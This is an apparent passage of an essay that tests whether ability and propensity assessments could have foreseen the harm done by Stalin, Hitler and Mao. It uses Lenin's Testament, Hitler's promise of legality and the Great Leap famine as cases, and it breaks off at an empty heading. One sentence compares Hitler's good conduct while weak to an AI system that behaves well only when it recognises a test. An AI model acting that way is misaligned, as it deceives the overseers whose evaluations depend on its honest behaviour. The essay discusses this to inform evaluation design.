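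Roberts thinks that Stalin had high emotional intelligence but no compassion for anyone he considered an enemy, and that he used his insight into people to imagine the worst of them. Another review of Khlevniuk's book, *Stalin understood the power of terror so well because he constantly feared* (2015), emphasises Stalin's self-control. Stalin had dozens of his friends and relatives killed, and there is no record that he ever hinted he knew about it.

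This evidence bears most directly on executive functions and social cognition, two of the ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues propose to score. Stalin held on to goals for decades, suppressed reactions that would have given him away, and understood what other people wanted. His reading suggests that he was good at learning, and his working hours suggest sustained attention. His command of detail implies a good memory, although his secretariat and his notes in margins could have made up for an ordinary one. The papers contain almost nothing on perception or on how quickly he reasoned. Khlevniuk also distrusts much of the testimony. Gibbs (2016) explains in *The Inner Life of a Dictatorship* that Stalin's associates could not write freely while he lived, and afterwards they all had reasons to make themselves look better. Visitors' logs and annotated reports are safer evidence because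 nobody produced them to influence a biographer.

Stalin's victory over his rivals is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because he was also lucky. In the Open Society Foundations' public conversation *Stalin/Putin* (2015), Kotkin points out that Lenin created the post of General Secretary for Stalin in April 1922 and had a stroke the next month. Stalin was already running the party's daily business and controlling appointments before any contest for the succession began.

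Stalin's worst failure of judgement came in 1941. By a count cited in the CIA's review of *What Stalin Knew*, he received 87 separate and credible warnings that Germany was about to invade. Gellately says Stalin was convinced that Germany had no need to invade because he was supplying its economy. He had some excuse for doubting the warnings, because they kept being wrong about the date. An account on Weapons and Warfare lists at least fourteen predicted dates that had passed by 21 June. The Germans attacked the next morning. A week later, as The New York Review of Books recounts, Stalin failed to appear at the Kremlin.

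Burnell and colleagues include confidence calibration, the ability to judge how likely one is to be right, under metacognition. Stalin's calibration about Hitler was terrible, and a good test might have caught the weakness. A low score would have helped anyone deciding whether he should command an army, but it would not have shown what he was willing to do to Soviet peasants.

### What Lenin wrote

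Lenin had a second stroke in December 1922. From 23 December he dictated notes for the next party congress because he feared that a quarrel between Stalin and Trotsky would split the party. In these notes, known as the *Letter to the Congress*, he called them the two outstanding leaders of the Central Committee, the party's governing body. He thought Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, was "personally perhaps the most capable man" on the committee, but too sure of himself and too fond of purely administrative work. He wrote that Stalin, as General Secretary, now had "unlimited authority" ("immense power" in another translation, *Lenin's Testament*, 1957), and that he was not sure Stalin would always use it with enough caution.

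Lenin's doubt was about Stalin's propensity, in the sense used here. He questioned what Stalin would do with the power that came with the job, not whether Stalin could do the job.

On 4 January 1923 Lenin added a harsher paragraph. Stalin was "too rude", he wrote, which was tolerable among Communists but intolerable in a General Secretary. He suggested that the comrades find a way to replace Stalin with someone who differed from him only in being more tolerant, loyal, polite and considerate, and less capricious. Lenin was asking for a man of the same ability with different tendencies, which is very close to the comparison between agents A and B in the first section. He also thought that a bad trait was less acceptable in a job with more power. He expected readers to find all this trivial, but warned that it could become decisive.

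Lenin deserves only limited credit as a prophet, because he predicted a split in the party and wrote nothing about famine or mass executions. The traits he listed are common in bad managers who never kill anyone. He also criticized everyone else he discussed, although Stalin was the only one he wanted to remove. He objected mostly to how Stalin treated other Communists, not to cruelty in general. Gellately points out that Lenin himself abolished press freedom within days of taking power and founded the secret police before the end of 1917.

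Two incidents led to the criticism. In autumn 1922 Stalin was forcing Georgia into the new Soviet federation on terms that the local Communists opposed, and he used his control over appointments to remove them. His ally Sergo Ordzhonikidze slapped a Georgian who had called him "Stalin's mule". In a note quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2022), a Trotskyist publication, Lenin blamed Stalin's haste, his "infatuation with pure administration" and his spite.

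The other incident was personal. The party leadership had put Stalin in charge of Lenin's medical regime, including who could see him. On 22 December Stalin telephoned Lenin's wife, Nadezhda Krupskaya, and shouted at her for letting Lenin do political work against doctors' orders. Some historians think Lenin had heard about the call by the time he dictated the January paragraph. But his letter demanding an apology dates from 5 March, so he may not have known until then, and Georgia is the safer explanation for the paragraph.

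### How Stalin survived the letter

On Stalin's orders, Lenin's secretary, Maria Volodicheva, burned one typed copy of the early notes, but four others stayed in a safe. In March 1923 a third stroke left Lenin unable to speak. Krupskaya held on to the character sketches, hoping he would recover, so the April congress did not hear them. After Lenin died in January 1924, she sent them to the Central Committee's Secretariat, which Stalin ran.

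The Central Committee heard the letter that May, just before the next congress. Its leaders then had it read to each regional delegation separately, so the whole congress never debated it, and they did not publish it. The editors' introduction to *Lenin's Testament* attributes this to pressure from Stalin, Zinoviev and Kamenev, who were running the party together. Kamenev read the letter to senior delegates, according to a recollection of Trotsky's given in Russian Life (2008).

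Stalin gave his own version in a speech of October 1927, quoted in an online discussion called *Female ruler of Russia/USSR*. He said that every delegation, including Trotsky, Kamenev and Zinoviev, had obliged him to stay. He said he then asked the Central Committee to release him, and asked again a year later, but it refused both times. Stalin risked little by making these offers, because his allies had a majority and many officials owed him their jobs, so the offers are weak evidence that he was willing to give up power. Hitler also showed good conduct of this kind when he was not yet strong enough to do without it.

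Lenin's colleagues had reasons to ignore his advice about Stalin. Zinoviev and Kamenev feared Trotsky more than Stalin. The letter also contained remarks about them, including a reminder that they had opposed the seizure of power in 1917, and any colleague who used it against Stalin would draw attention to what Lenin had written about the rest of them. Trotsky had the most to gain from publishing the letter, but he went along with the decision not to. When the American writer Max Eastman described the letter's concealment in 1925, Trotsky gave in to pressure from the leadership and called the charge a slander.

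Kotkin offers a simpler explanation, that Stalin's sociopathic behaviour was not yet visible. He told Open Society Foundations that these men worked with Stalin every day between 1922 and 1924 and passed up several chances to remove him. They had ambitions of their own, he argues, and would surely have acted if they had thought him dangerous.

This argument is good when applied to murder, but less convincing when applied to the milder faults that Lenin named. In the summer of 1923 Zinoviev wrote that Lenin's description of Stalin was "a thousand times correct", yet he helped keep Stalin in office the following year. He probably believed that Stalin was a bully but was on his side.

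The New York Times printed the full text of Lenin's letter in October 1926, according to the foreword to Trotsky's *On the Suppressed Testament of Lenin* (1932). That same year, Stalin read it aloud to the Central Committee because copies were already circulating in the party. In the 1927 speech he turned Lenin's criticism into a boast about defending the party. He admitted that he was rude, but only, he said, to people who "grossly and perfidiously wreck and split the Party". The Soviet public couldn't read the letter until the journal Kommunist published it as Lenin's *Last Testament* (1956).

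### Did Lenin write it?

Kotkin doubts that Lenin wrote the letter. According to an online profile, *Stephen Kotkin*, one of his reasons is that Lenin's secretaries did not log the dictations in the usual way. Lenin was also very ill. Kotkin suggests that Krupskaya may have written the letter. The Russian historian Valentin Sakharov had argued in 2003 that someone forged it to ruin Stalin and promote Trotsky.

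Most historians reject the claim that the letter was forged. Neither Stalin nor any of the other men it criticised ever called it a forgery, though Stalin had every reason to. Stalin's wife was one of Lenin's secretaries, which would have made a forgery hard to hide. Kotkin concedes that Krupskaya had no reason to favour Trotsky, with whom she had longer and deeper differences than with Stalin. The historian Christopher Read, quoted in the same online discussion as Stalin's speech, adds that Lenin's sister Maria was close to Stalin and would have been unlikely to go along with an attack on him. Read thinks the letter's oddities arose because Lenin was ill and his thoughts were written down through his household. That seems the most likely explanation, and Kotkin accepts that it is possible.

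If Kotkin were right, the letter would lose some of its value, because Krupskaya had a personal grievance, whereas Lenin was judging a man he had promoted. But its date would hardly change, since even on Kotkin's account the letter had surfaced by June 1923, six years before mass collectivisation began.

### The later harm, and what could be seen before it

Collectivisation forced about a hundred million peasants off their own plots and onto state-controlled farms. Alexei Rykov, the head of the government, was as committed a Communist as Stalin and also wanted socialist farming eventually, but he warned that imposing it by force would be a catastrophe. Stalin went ahead, and the country lost more than half its livestock and, by Kotkin's figures, five to seven million people to famine. Gellately finds two accounts of the famine in Khlevniuk's book. In one, the government used hunger as a punishment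 and refused every chance to relieve it. In the other, Stalin agreed to lower the grain quotas in 1933, but too late. Under either account, he persisted after he knew that people were starving, so he was a malign leader in the sense used here.

The Great Terror followed. Secret-police totals compiled after Stalin's death show 353,074 death sentences in 1937 and 328,618 in 1938. The combined figure of 681,692, about 930 a day for two years, leaves out people who died under interrogation or in the camps. Gibbs quotes Khlevniuk's finding that the large operations rarely departed from Stalin's orders. Khlevniuk estimates that Stalin had at least a million people imprisoned or executed every year of his rule.

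Before 1929, someone watching Stalin could have known about these acts:

| Date | What Stalin did | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Used terror as a civil-war commissar at Tsaritsyn | Party leaders |
| Autumn 1922 | Removed Georgian Communists who opposed him | The Georgians, Lenin, the Central Committee |
| December 1922 | Shouted at Krupskaya | Krupskaya and Kamenev, later Lenin |
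| 1925–27 | Turned on Zinoviev and Kamenev, then had them and Trotsky expelled from the party | The whole party |
| January 1928 | Toured Siberia and ordered officials to seize grain and prosecute peasants who held it back | Party leaders, local officials, peasants |
| May–July 1928 | Backed the Shakhty trial, in which engineers faced false charges of sabotage and five were shot | Newspaper readers, though most could not tell that the charges were false |

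The early entries are weaker evidence than they look, because plenty of Communist commanders, including Trotsky, used terror in the civil war. The events of 1918 would not have singled Stalin out. His acts in 1928 distinguish him much more clearly, since he was now using force against people who were not fighting him. Bukharin, at least, drew the right conclusion. In July 1928 he secretly visited Kamenev and told him that Stalin was an unprincipled intriguer who would destroy them, but by then Stalin was too strong for them to remove.

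Other supposed signs appear only in hindsight. Émigrés who had known Stalin at school recalled him as strange or cruel, but they were writing decades later, after the Terror. Kotkin found almost no documents to support the story that Stalin's father beat him, and adds that a beating would explain nothing anyway. One of Stalin's books contains an underlined saying, attributed to Genghis Khan, that the conqueror's peace of mind requires the death of the conquered. But his colleagues did not look through his library, and people underline things for many reasons.

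### An assessment that bound nobody

Lenin noticed a propensity in Stalin early, described it fairly well and recommended a sensible response. If he was wrong about Stalin, the party would only have lost a good administrator from one post, and it could have given him another. That loss was worth accepting to avoid even a small chance that a man with so much power would misuse it.

But Lenin only asked the comrades to "think about a way" of removing Stalin. He named no successor, set no deadline and did not ask for a vote. The decision fell to people who needed Stalin's help, and the letter ended up in Stalin's own office. The independent audit that Burnell and colleagues want for their tests would not have helped in 1924, because nobody in the leadership disputed that the letter was genuine or that Stalin was rude. The party had no rule, agreed before anyone knew whom it would affect, about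 what had to happen to a General Secretary who got such a report.

Lenin proposed to check the leadership by bringing dozens of ordinary workers onto the Central Committee and merging two inspection bodies into one that could oversee the Politburo, the small group at the top. Belykh (2022), in *Testament or Action Plan?*, finds that the workers never joined the committee and that the merged inspectorate had no control over the Politburo.

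Kotkin thinks Stalin became what he was partly through the experience of being a dictator. If so, even a perfect assessment in 1923 would have missed the part of the danger that did not exist yet. The party would have had to repeat the assessment as Stalin's power grew, but each time he would have had more control over who carried it out.

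## Hitler: declared aims and good conduct while weak

Adolf Hitler's aims were public, unlike Lenin's warning about Stalin, which at first only party members heard. Hitler took over the National Socialist German Workers' Party, the Nazis, in 1921, and for more than a decade he told the public that he would abolish democracy and get rid of the Jews. He also swore in court that he would seek power only by legal means. The politicians who made him chancellor on 30 January 1933 knew about both the threats and the promise and thought they could control him.

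### An uneven set of abilities

Unlike his subordinates at Nuremberg, Hitler never took an intelligence test, so biographers have to judge his abilities from his career and from witnesses' accounts, and they disagree. Ian Kershaw, whose two-volume life came out in 1998 and 2000, asked how a man with "so few intellectual gifts and social attributes" could have had such an effect on the world, and looked for most of the answer in German society. His earlier, shorter study, *Hitler*, warns readers not to overrate Hitler's personality as a source of his power, but not to ignore it either. Volker Ullrich, in *Hitler: Ascent 1889–1939*, thinks most biographers have underrated him. He describes Hitler as an extraordinary speaker and a fairly gifted actor who could assess a political situation faster than his rivals and hide his intentions from friends as well as enemies.

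Hitler used a good deal of technique in his speeches. *Hopping in His Matchbox*, Ascherson's review of Ullrich's book, describes how he arrived late on purpose, after a warm-up, and preferred halls with wide rows of seats so that more people sat close to him. He began with a long, dull recital of facts, then raised his voice by almost an octave and doubled his pace. Ascherson thinks most of Hitler's famous rages were calculated too. In talks with the British politician Anthony Eden, Hitler came across as quick-witted, with a remarkable memory.

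Hitler was much worse at administration. *Working towards the Führer*, a review of Kershaw in the London Review of Books, says he hesitated in crises, seldom cared about details and let officials push in different directions until he had to choose, usually for the more radical course. Ullrich replies that the tangle of competing offices kept Hitler's position secure, which may be true but is evidence of cunning rather than good administration.

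His judgement of risk was also poor. He repeatedly staked everything on one outcome, and in 1941 he invaded the Soviet Union while still at war with Britain, then declared war on the United States. His rise is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. According to a review of three histories of the period in The New York Review of Books, his schemes of late 1932 kept failing until the last days of January 1933, when other people's intrigues rescued him.

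An examiner in 1932 could not have known about Eden or the Soviet Union. A guess at Hitler's scores on DeepMind's ten faculties, based mostly on what people could have observed by then, might look like this:

| Faculty | Evidence | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Speeches that filled halls | Very high for speech |
| Social cognition | Persuasion, acting, concealment | Very high |
| Problem solving | Won every crisis inside his party | High in politics |
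| Learning | Changed tactics after a failed revolt | Fairly high |
| Memory | Witnesses, many of them later | Probably high |
| Executive functions | Kept the same main aims for years, but worked irregularly | Mixed |
| Metacognition | Overconfident, all-or-nothing bets | Low |
| Perception, attention, reasoning | Very little | Unknown |

These scores describe Hitler as a brilliant campaigner who should not run a ministry. The description was fair, but it would have been no help in 1932 and might have done harm. A reader could easily have concluded, as many people in Berlin did, that a man who was bad at governing would need experienced people around him and would end up doing what they wanted.

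### Threats in public

On 8 November 1923 Hitler tried to seize power in Munich by force. The next day police stopped his march with gunfire. Four policemen and more than a dozen of his followers died. At his trial for treason he warned that "today's accused" would one day "become the accusers", as Linder recounts in *The 1924 Trial of Adolf Hitler*. The court sentenced him to five years, but he was free by Christmas 1924.

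Hitler began *Mein Kampf* in prison, and it appeared in two volumes in 1925 and 1926. In *Wait Calmly*, a 2017 article for Zeit Online, Ullrich lists the aims Hitler set out there and in countless speeches. He intended to abolish the democratic system, "eradicate" Marxism (which to him included the moderate Social Democrats), "remove" the Jews from Germany and conquer land in the east. The book didn't contain a plan for death camps. A reader in 1930 could have taken "remove" to mean expulsion, but expelling half a million people would still have been a grave crime.

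The third sign came from Potempa, a village in Upper Silesia. On the night of 9 August 1932, five uniformed stormtroopers from the SA, the Nazis' private army, broke into the home of a Communist miner named Konrad Pietrzuch and beat him to death in front of his mother. An emergency decree imposing the death penalty for political murder had taken effect two hours earlier, according to *Fear New Serious Attacks with Jews as Principal Victims*, a report by the Jewish news agency JTA. On 22 August a special court sentenced the five to death.

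Hitler sent the murderers a telegram that promised them his loyalty and called their freedom a question of honour. *Nazis' Anger at Government*, a United Press Association dispatch of 23 August, reported this to newspaper readers in New Zealand. On 2 September the Prussian government commuted the death sentences. Taranaki Daily News reported in *Sentences Commuted* (1932) that the grounds were that the men had not known about the decree. JTA's *Death Sentences of 5 Nazis Commuted to Life Terms by German Government* described the decision as a concession to Hitler. The murderers went free in March 1933, soon after he took office.

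The telegram is the best evidence of the three. When Hitler sent it in August 1932, he was asking for the highest office in the country, and he publicly sided with men who had just killed someone in the victim's home. He was 34 at the time of the putsch and could say he had changed since, and people could dismiss *Mein Kampf* as talk.

### The oath at Leipzig

On 25 September 1930 Hitler appeared as a defence witness at the treason trial of three young army officers who had tried to form Nazi cells in their regiments. Eleven days earlier his party had gone from 12 seats to 107 in the Reichstag, the German parliament. According to the chronology on the website *Weimarer Republik*, he testified that he would build his "Third Reich" by constitutional means, and this statement soon became famous as the "oath of legality".

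In the same testimony, Hitler said that "heads would roll" once the Nazis were in power (German History in Documents and Images, *Hitler on the Witness Stand at the Reich Court in Leipzig*). According to *Wake Up, Germany*, a United Press Association newspaper report, he predicted a couple more elections, then the repudiation of all the treaties forced on Germany, and then a revolution.

So Hitler's oath covered only how he would gain power, not how he would govern, and he told the court roughly what would follow. His propaganda chief, Joseph Goebbels, had already written in 1928 that democracy's big joke was to give its mortal enemies the tools to destroy it. Hitler kept the oath in a narrow sense. He made no second attempt to overthrow the state by force, and he became chancellor because the president appointed him, although his stormtroopers went on attacking Communists and Socialists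 in the streets.

### The plan to contain him

President Paul von Hindenburg at first rightly refused to give Hitler full power. In July 1932 the Nazis won 37.4% of the vote and became the largest party. On 13 August Hindenburg offered Hitler a place in Franz von Papen's conservative government. Hitler refused and demanded full control for himself and his party. According to minutes published by German History in Documents and Images, Hindenburg answered that he could not justify giving all power to one party, especially one biased against people with different views. Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor less than six months later.

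Papen did most to change his mind. He had lost the chancellorship late in 1932 and wanted revenge on his successor, General Kurt von Schleicher. He met Hitler secretly at a banker's house in Cologne on 4 January 1933. According to *The Nazi "Seizure" of Power*, Hitler opened the talks by complaining about August, including the Potempa convictions, and Papen tried to soothe him. Papen treated the whole affair as a quarrel to patch up, though the telegram should have been a reason to stop talking to Hitler.

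Papen and his allies had reasons to think the risk was small. They shared several of Hitler's aims, such as ending parliamentary government, rearming and throwing off the Versailles peace treaty, and Ullrich says they dismissed the rest as rhetoric he would drop in office. The Nazis also looked weaker, because they had lost two million votes in November and were deep in debt. The historian Peter Fritzsche, whose book the New York Review article discusses, argues that this decline made the conservatives hurry, because they needed Hitler's voters to support an authoritarian government and could not let him ruin his party.

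The cabinet also had only three Nazis, against nine conservatives. Hindenburg commanded the army and could dismiss the chancellor. Papen boasted that within two months they would push Hitler so far into the corner that "he'll squeak". Time magazine's *Germany: Hitler Into Chancellor* named the anti-Hitler "safeguards", including Papen, the foreign minister Konstantin von Neurath and the defence minister Werner von Blomberg, a general who would supposedly keep the army out of Nazi mischief. In August 1934 Blomberg had every soldier swear personal obedience to Hitler, and Papen and Neurath were later tried at Nuremberg.

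Hitler's opponents made much the same mistake. The Social Democrat Kurt Schumacher called him a "decoration piece" for the press magnate Alfred Hugenberg, the new economics minister. Theodor Wolff, who edited a liberal Berlin newspaper, expected attacks on the press and a ban on the Communists, but thought violence would not go beyond a certain limit. The journalist Sebastian Haffner recalled that he felt "icy horror" at the news, but that he and his father talked it over that evening and agreed there was no cause for alarm.

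The conservatives' plan relied on outnumbering the Nazis in the cabinet, but the Nazis had taken the ministries that controlled the police. Wilhelm Frick got the national interior ministry and Hermann Göring the Prussian one, and Prussia held almost three fifths of Germany's population. The men who were supposed to restrain Hitler also wanted to end the Reichstag's power themselves, so they had little reason to defend it.

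### What he did as the limits fell

In February 1933 Hitler got Hindenburg to call new elections and restrict the press and public meetings. On 22 February Göring made auxiliary policemen of about 50,000 stormtroopers and other paramilitaries. After a fire gutted the Reichstag building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that let the police hold people without trial and let the government take over the federal states. Even with their opponents in jail or in hiding, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote on 5 March, but their conservative partners' 8% gave the government a thin majority.

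The Enabling Act of 23 March let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, even laws that broke the constitution. It needed a two-thirds majority, so the government kept the Communist deputies out, stormtroopers filled the building, and Hitler won over the Catholic Centre Party with promises to respect the churches. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. Ryback (2025), in *How Hitler Dismantled a Democracy in 53 Days*, stresses that Hitler used constitutional means to destroy the constitution. In January, Hitler had promised Hugenberg that the cabinet would stay unchanged after the elections, but Hugenberg was out by the end of June, and by mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

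The SA's leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted his men to replace the army, which alarmed the generals. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 Hitler had Röhm and at least 80 other people killed without trial. The dead included Schleicher and his wife, Hitler's former party organiser Gregor Strasser and two of Papen's close aides. The army, the one institution that could still have stopped Hitler, was glad to see Röhm gone and accepted the murder of two of its own generals. On 3 July the cabinet declared the killings lawful. When Hindenburg died a month later, Hitler added the president's powers to his own.

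Hitler had intended much of this for years, but some of it came from the people around him. In February 1934 an official named Werner Willikens told colleagues it was their duty to "work towards the Führer", which meant guessing what Hitler wanted and doing it unasked. Kershaw, who made the phrase famous, argued that officials competed for favour with ever more extreme proposals, which Hitler then approved. Power therefore freed Hitler to act on his wishes and also brought him thousands of ambitious helpers, so even a perfect reading of his mind in 1932 would have underestimated the harm to come.

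### Predicting Hitler from a distance

In the spring of 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer what sort of person Hitler was and what he might do if the war went against him. Stein's *Background to A Psychological Profile of Adolph Hitler* describes how Langer's team worked. They interviewed people in the United States and Canada who had known Hitler, and collected more than 11,000 pages of extracts. The analysts first agreed that he was probably a "neurotic psychopath". They then treated evidence that fitted this diagnosis as more likely to be reliable than evidence that did not.

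That procedure is circular, since evidence chosen for its fit cannot show that the diagnosis was right. Miale and Selzer's reading of the Nuremberg inkblots had a similar fault. Langer was at least open about the problems in his preface to *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*. He called the material "extremely scant and spotty" and said he filled the gaps from clinical experience with similar patients.

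Langer ends the report with eight ways Hitler's career might finish, and picks suicide as the most plausible. Hitler shot himself on 30 April 1945. Langer also correctly predicted that Hitler would appear in public less, fight on to the end, and neither flee abroad nor let the Allies capture him. But he wrongly expected Hitler to retreat to his mountain house near Berchtesgaden and stage a dramatic death. Hitler stayed in a Berlin bunker. Langer thought an army revolt unlikely, but officers attempted one in July 1944. His worst error was to write that the complete extermination of the Jews would follow if a Jew assassinated Hitler, when the Germans had already murdered millions of Jews and the Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination in December 1942.

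People remember that Langer predicted Hitler's suicide. The historian Robert Waite, quoted by Time in *Behavior: The Two Hitlers*, praised Langer's method for predictions of "uncanny accuracy". But a correct prediction supports a method only to the extent that people without the method would have got it wrong. Langer notes that Hitler had often threatened suicide, so a careful newspaper reader might have made the same guess. If that reader had put the chance at 40% and Langer had put it at 60%, the suicide would favour Langer by only 1.5 to 1. The Harvard psychologist Henry Murray (1943) also predicted suicide, but he had worked with Langer, so his prediction was not independent confirmation. Binion (2006), in *Hitler and Murray's Hitler*, calls Murray's profile useless for understanding Hitler and a typical wartime attempt to make the enemy look sick.

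Langer was also answering an easier question than the one Hindenburg had faced. By 1943 everyone knew that Hitler was dangerous, and Langer's report was about how he would behave as he lost power. Even if Langer's method worked for that, it might have failed in 1932, when Hindenburg had to judge what Hitler would do with more power.

### Conduct and the balance of power

Hitler's behaviour makes more sense when set beside his strength at the time:

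| Date | His position | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1923 | Expected Bavaria's leaders to join him | Tried to seize power by force |
| September 1930 | Second-largest party | Swore to stay within the law |
| August 1932 | Largest party, at its peak | Refused to share power |
| January 1933 | Losing votes and in debt | Accepted a coalition |
| March 1933 | Police in Nazi hands | Took lawmaking from the Reichstag |
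| June 1934 | No legal opposition, generals on his side | Had rivals shot |

The first four rows were public, or nearly so, before Hitler took office, and they already show him asking for more when he was strong. This pattern doesn't always hold. After the losses of November 1932 he still held out for rule by presidential decree, and he didn't compromise until January. But it is a better guide than his eight years of staying mostly within the law after he left prison. Breaking the law would have done him serious harm in those years, so a sincere democrat and a patient enemy of democracy would both have obeyed it. An AI system that behaves well because it recognises a test poses the same problem.

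A natural objection is that most radicals who promise to obey the law do so. It is hard to say how many, but examples are easy to find. Germany's Social Democrats began as a revolutionary party that Bismarck tried to suppress, and by 1930 they were the republic's most reliable defenders. In Ireland, Éamon de Valera backed the losing side in a civil war against the new state, then entered parliament, won the election of 1932, governed for sixteen years and left office when he lost. A rule that barred everyone with a violent past would have excluded him, and it might have taught other rebels that giving up violence was pointless.

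Some invented numbers show how much of this objection to accept. Suppose that 100 radical leaders promise legality and five of them mean to break the promise once they are strong. If all 100 obey while they are weak, their obedience reveals nothing, and the chance that any one of them is lying stays at 5%. Now suppose that half of the liars, but only 2% of the others, would publicly side with political murderers. That makes 2.5 liars and 1.9 honest radicals, so a leader who sends such a telegram has about a 57% chance of being a liar:

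2.5 / (2.5 + 1.9) ≈ 0.57

The objection is therefore right that a promise to act legally is no reason for suspicion. But such a promise doesn't justify trusting someone who openly supports murderers, and years of obedience while weak should not cancel out that support.

An indicator based on this would have to record what an agent does at different levels of power, including in any small area where it already holds power. Before 1933 the Nazis had such an area in the small state of Thuringia, where Frick became interior and education minister in January 1930. He tried to fill the state's police with Nazis and created a university chair for a race theorist. The state parliament voted him out in April 1931, but in January 1933 Hindenburg made him interior minister of Germany.

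## Mao: the Great Leap Forward and the punishment of criticism

Mao Zedong led China from 1949 until he died in 1976. He presided over a famine that killed more people than Stalin's famine and Terror together, but few historians think he meant to starve anyone. He wanted China to become rich and communist very quickly. Hitler announced much of what he meant to do, and Stalin signed lists of people to be shot, but Mao would probably have passed a test that looked only for an intention to harm. His treatment of people who told him the Great Leap Forward was failing was much easier to observe than his intentions.

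### Good at war, bad at farming

Mao was clearly an able revolutionary. In 1934 the Chinese Communists were close to destruction, and about 86,000 of them began the retreat later called the Long March. Fewer than 10,000 finished it. Mao rose to the top of the party on the way. In *On Protracted War* (1938) he argued that Japan would advance, stall, and finally lose a long war, which is roughly what happened. His party learned to recruit and feed peasant armies behind enemy lines, and by 1949 those armies had beaten a larger and better-equipped Nationalist force. He also wrote vivid prose and well-regarded classical poetry. His generals deserve some of the credit for the victory, as do the Japanese, who had worn the Nationalists down. But Mao could hardly have held a losing movement together for so long without being very good at planning and persuasion.

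His grasp of economics and agronomy was much weaker. He promoted very deep ploughing and very close planting, on the mistaken theory that plants of the same kind don't compete with each other, and seedlings died. In 1958 he worried about what China would do with its surplus grain, and suggested that it might farm only a third of its land, leave another third fallow and plant the rest with trees and flowers.

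Mao knew he had this weakness. In *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), he called himself a complete outsider in economic construction and said, "I understand nothing about industrial planning." This accurate knowledge of his limits would raise his metacognition score under the framework of Burnell and colleagues, but it did not make him defer to people who knew more.

### How the Leap became a famine

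The Great Leap Forward began in 1958 as a campaign to overtake British industry within about fifteen years. Mao set a steel target of 10.7 million tonnes for that year, double the output of 1957. About 90 million people left their other work to smelt iron, often in small home-made furnaces, and much of the iron contained too much sulphur to use. Part of a good harvest rotted because too few people were left to bring it in. Meanwhile the party merged nearly all peasant households into about 26,000 communes, which took over their land and animals and fed them in canteens, at first with no limit on how much they ate.

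Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, since those who reported modest ones could be labelled doubters. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. By the next summer it had cut the figure to 240 million, but the true harvest was about 200 million, only 2.5% more than in 1957. The state collected grain according to the reported harvests, so villages had to make up the difference from their own food. In the spring of 1959 peasants also sowed six million hectares less than in 1957, partly because so many workers were elsewhere and partly because some districts were trying out Mao's idea of farming less land.

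Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that during the famine, and only then, death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. In an earlier version of the paper, Meng and colleagues put food production in 1959 at almost three times what the population needed to survive. They explain the pattern by procurement rules that took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust when a harvest fell short. Some invented figures, in kilograms of grain per person, show how this works:

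| | Richer village | Poorer village |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 220 |
| Quota, which leaves 200 for each person | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest, 30% below forecast | 210 | 154 |
| Left to eat | 110 | 134 |

The richer village goes hungrier even though it grows more. Nobody in this example wants anyone to starve. An official could prevent most of the harm by lowering the quotas after the harvest, but he would need honest reports from the villages and superiors willing to act on them.

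### Peng's letter and Mao's answer

For a while China seemed to have such superiors. According to *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), by the political scientist Thomas Bernstein, Mao strongly condemned officials in late 1958 for exhausting peasants without enough food or rest, which had already led to epidemics and deaths. He recognised that officials did this largely because they feared being labelled "rightist", the party's word for an enemy of socialism. In April 1959 he wrote to officials across the country that pressure from above caused many of their lies. He also told senior colleagues to imitate Hai Rui, a sixteenth-century official famous for criticising his emperor.

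Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, took this advice. He came from a peasant family so poor that one of his brothers had starved to death, and he had commanded the Chinese army in Korea. On a tour of Hunan province in late 1958, he found an exhibition that had swapped the harvest figures for 1957 and 1958 to make the Leap look like a success. A disabled veteran slipped him a verse about withered crops, begging him to speak up for the people. Peng then telegraphed Beijing, recommending that the state collect 45 million tonnes of grain instead of 60 million.

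In July 1959 the leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort, to correct the Leap's excesses. Peng went to talk to Mao on 12 July but found him asleep, so he sent him a private letter two days later. The letter first praised the Leap's achievements, then said that exaggeration had spread to every region and department, that "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" had led the party into errors, and that political enthusiasm could not replace economic laws. Peng wrote that the steel campaign had brought "losses and gains", putting the losses first.

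Mao had the letter printed and handed out. For about a week the delegates discussed it fairly normally. Some thought it too harsh, but several praised it, and the prime minister, Zhou Enlai, saw nothing much wrong with it. On 21 July Peng, by now uneasy, asked for the copies back. The same day Zhang Wentian, a deputy foreign minister, defended him. Zhang said that telling officials to be brave was not enough, because people are afraid of losing their heads, and that leaders had to make it safe to disagree.

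Mao answered on 23 July. He took the main responsibility for the steel campaign, which he called a great catastrophe, and rejected the idea that nobody could contradict the Chairman. Both statements would have earned him good marks on a questionnaire about openness to criticism. But he also described a principle he had kept since boyhood: "If people attack me, I will certainly attack them." He said that the critics were only thirty kilometres from the rightists, and that if the army would not follow him he would go to the countryside and raise another one.

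Three days later, Mao instructed the meeting to judge the person as well as the issue. Li Rui, one of his secretaries, recalled in Time's *No Dissent* (1999) that he had expected the Central Committee to amend the radical policies, and that the opposite happened. In August it condemned Peng, Zhang and two others as an "anti-party group", and Peng lost his ministry. In a letter of 9 September, reprinted in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, Peng thanked Mao for his patience and called the party's criticism "absolutely necessary". Red Guards beat him during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's later campaign against supposed enemies within the party, and he died in custody in 1974.

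The party defended itself by saying it had punished Peng for plotting, not for writing a letter. Schoenhals and Stone (1990), in *More Edited Records*, translate a speech of January 1962 in which Liu Shaoqi, then China's head of state, admitted that much of the letter was factually correct and that a Politburo member was entitled to send it. Liu said Peng's real offence was leading a secret faction with foreign connections. Peng had just come back from the Soviet bloc when he wrote the letter, but Schoenhals and Stone find little evidence of a plot. Even a sincere belief in a plot would not explain why Mao didn't lower the grain quotas, since he could have done so and still dismissed Peng as a conspirator.

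### More grain, fewer honest reports

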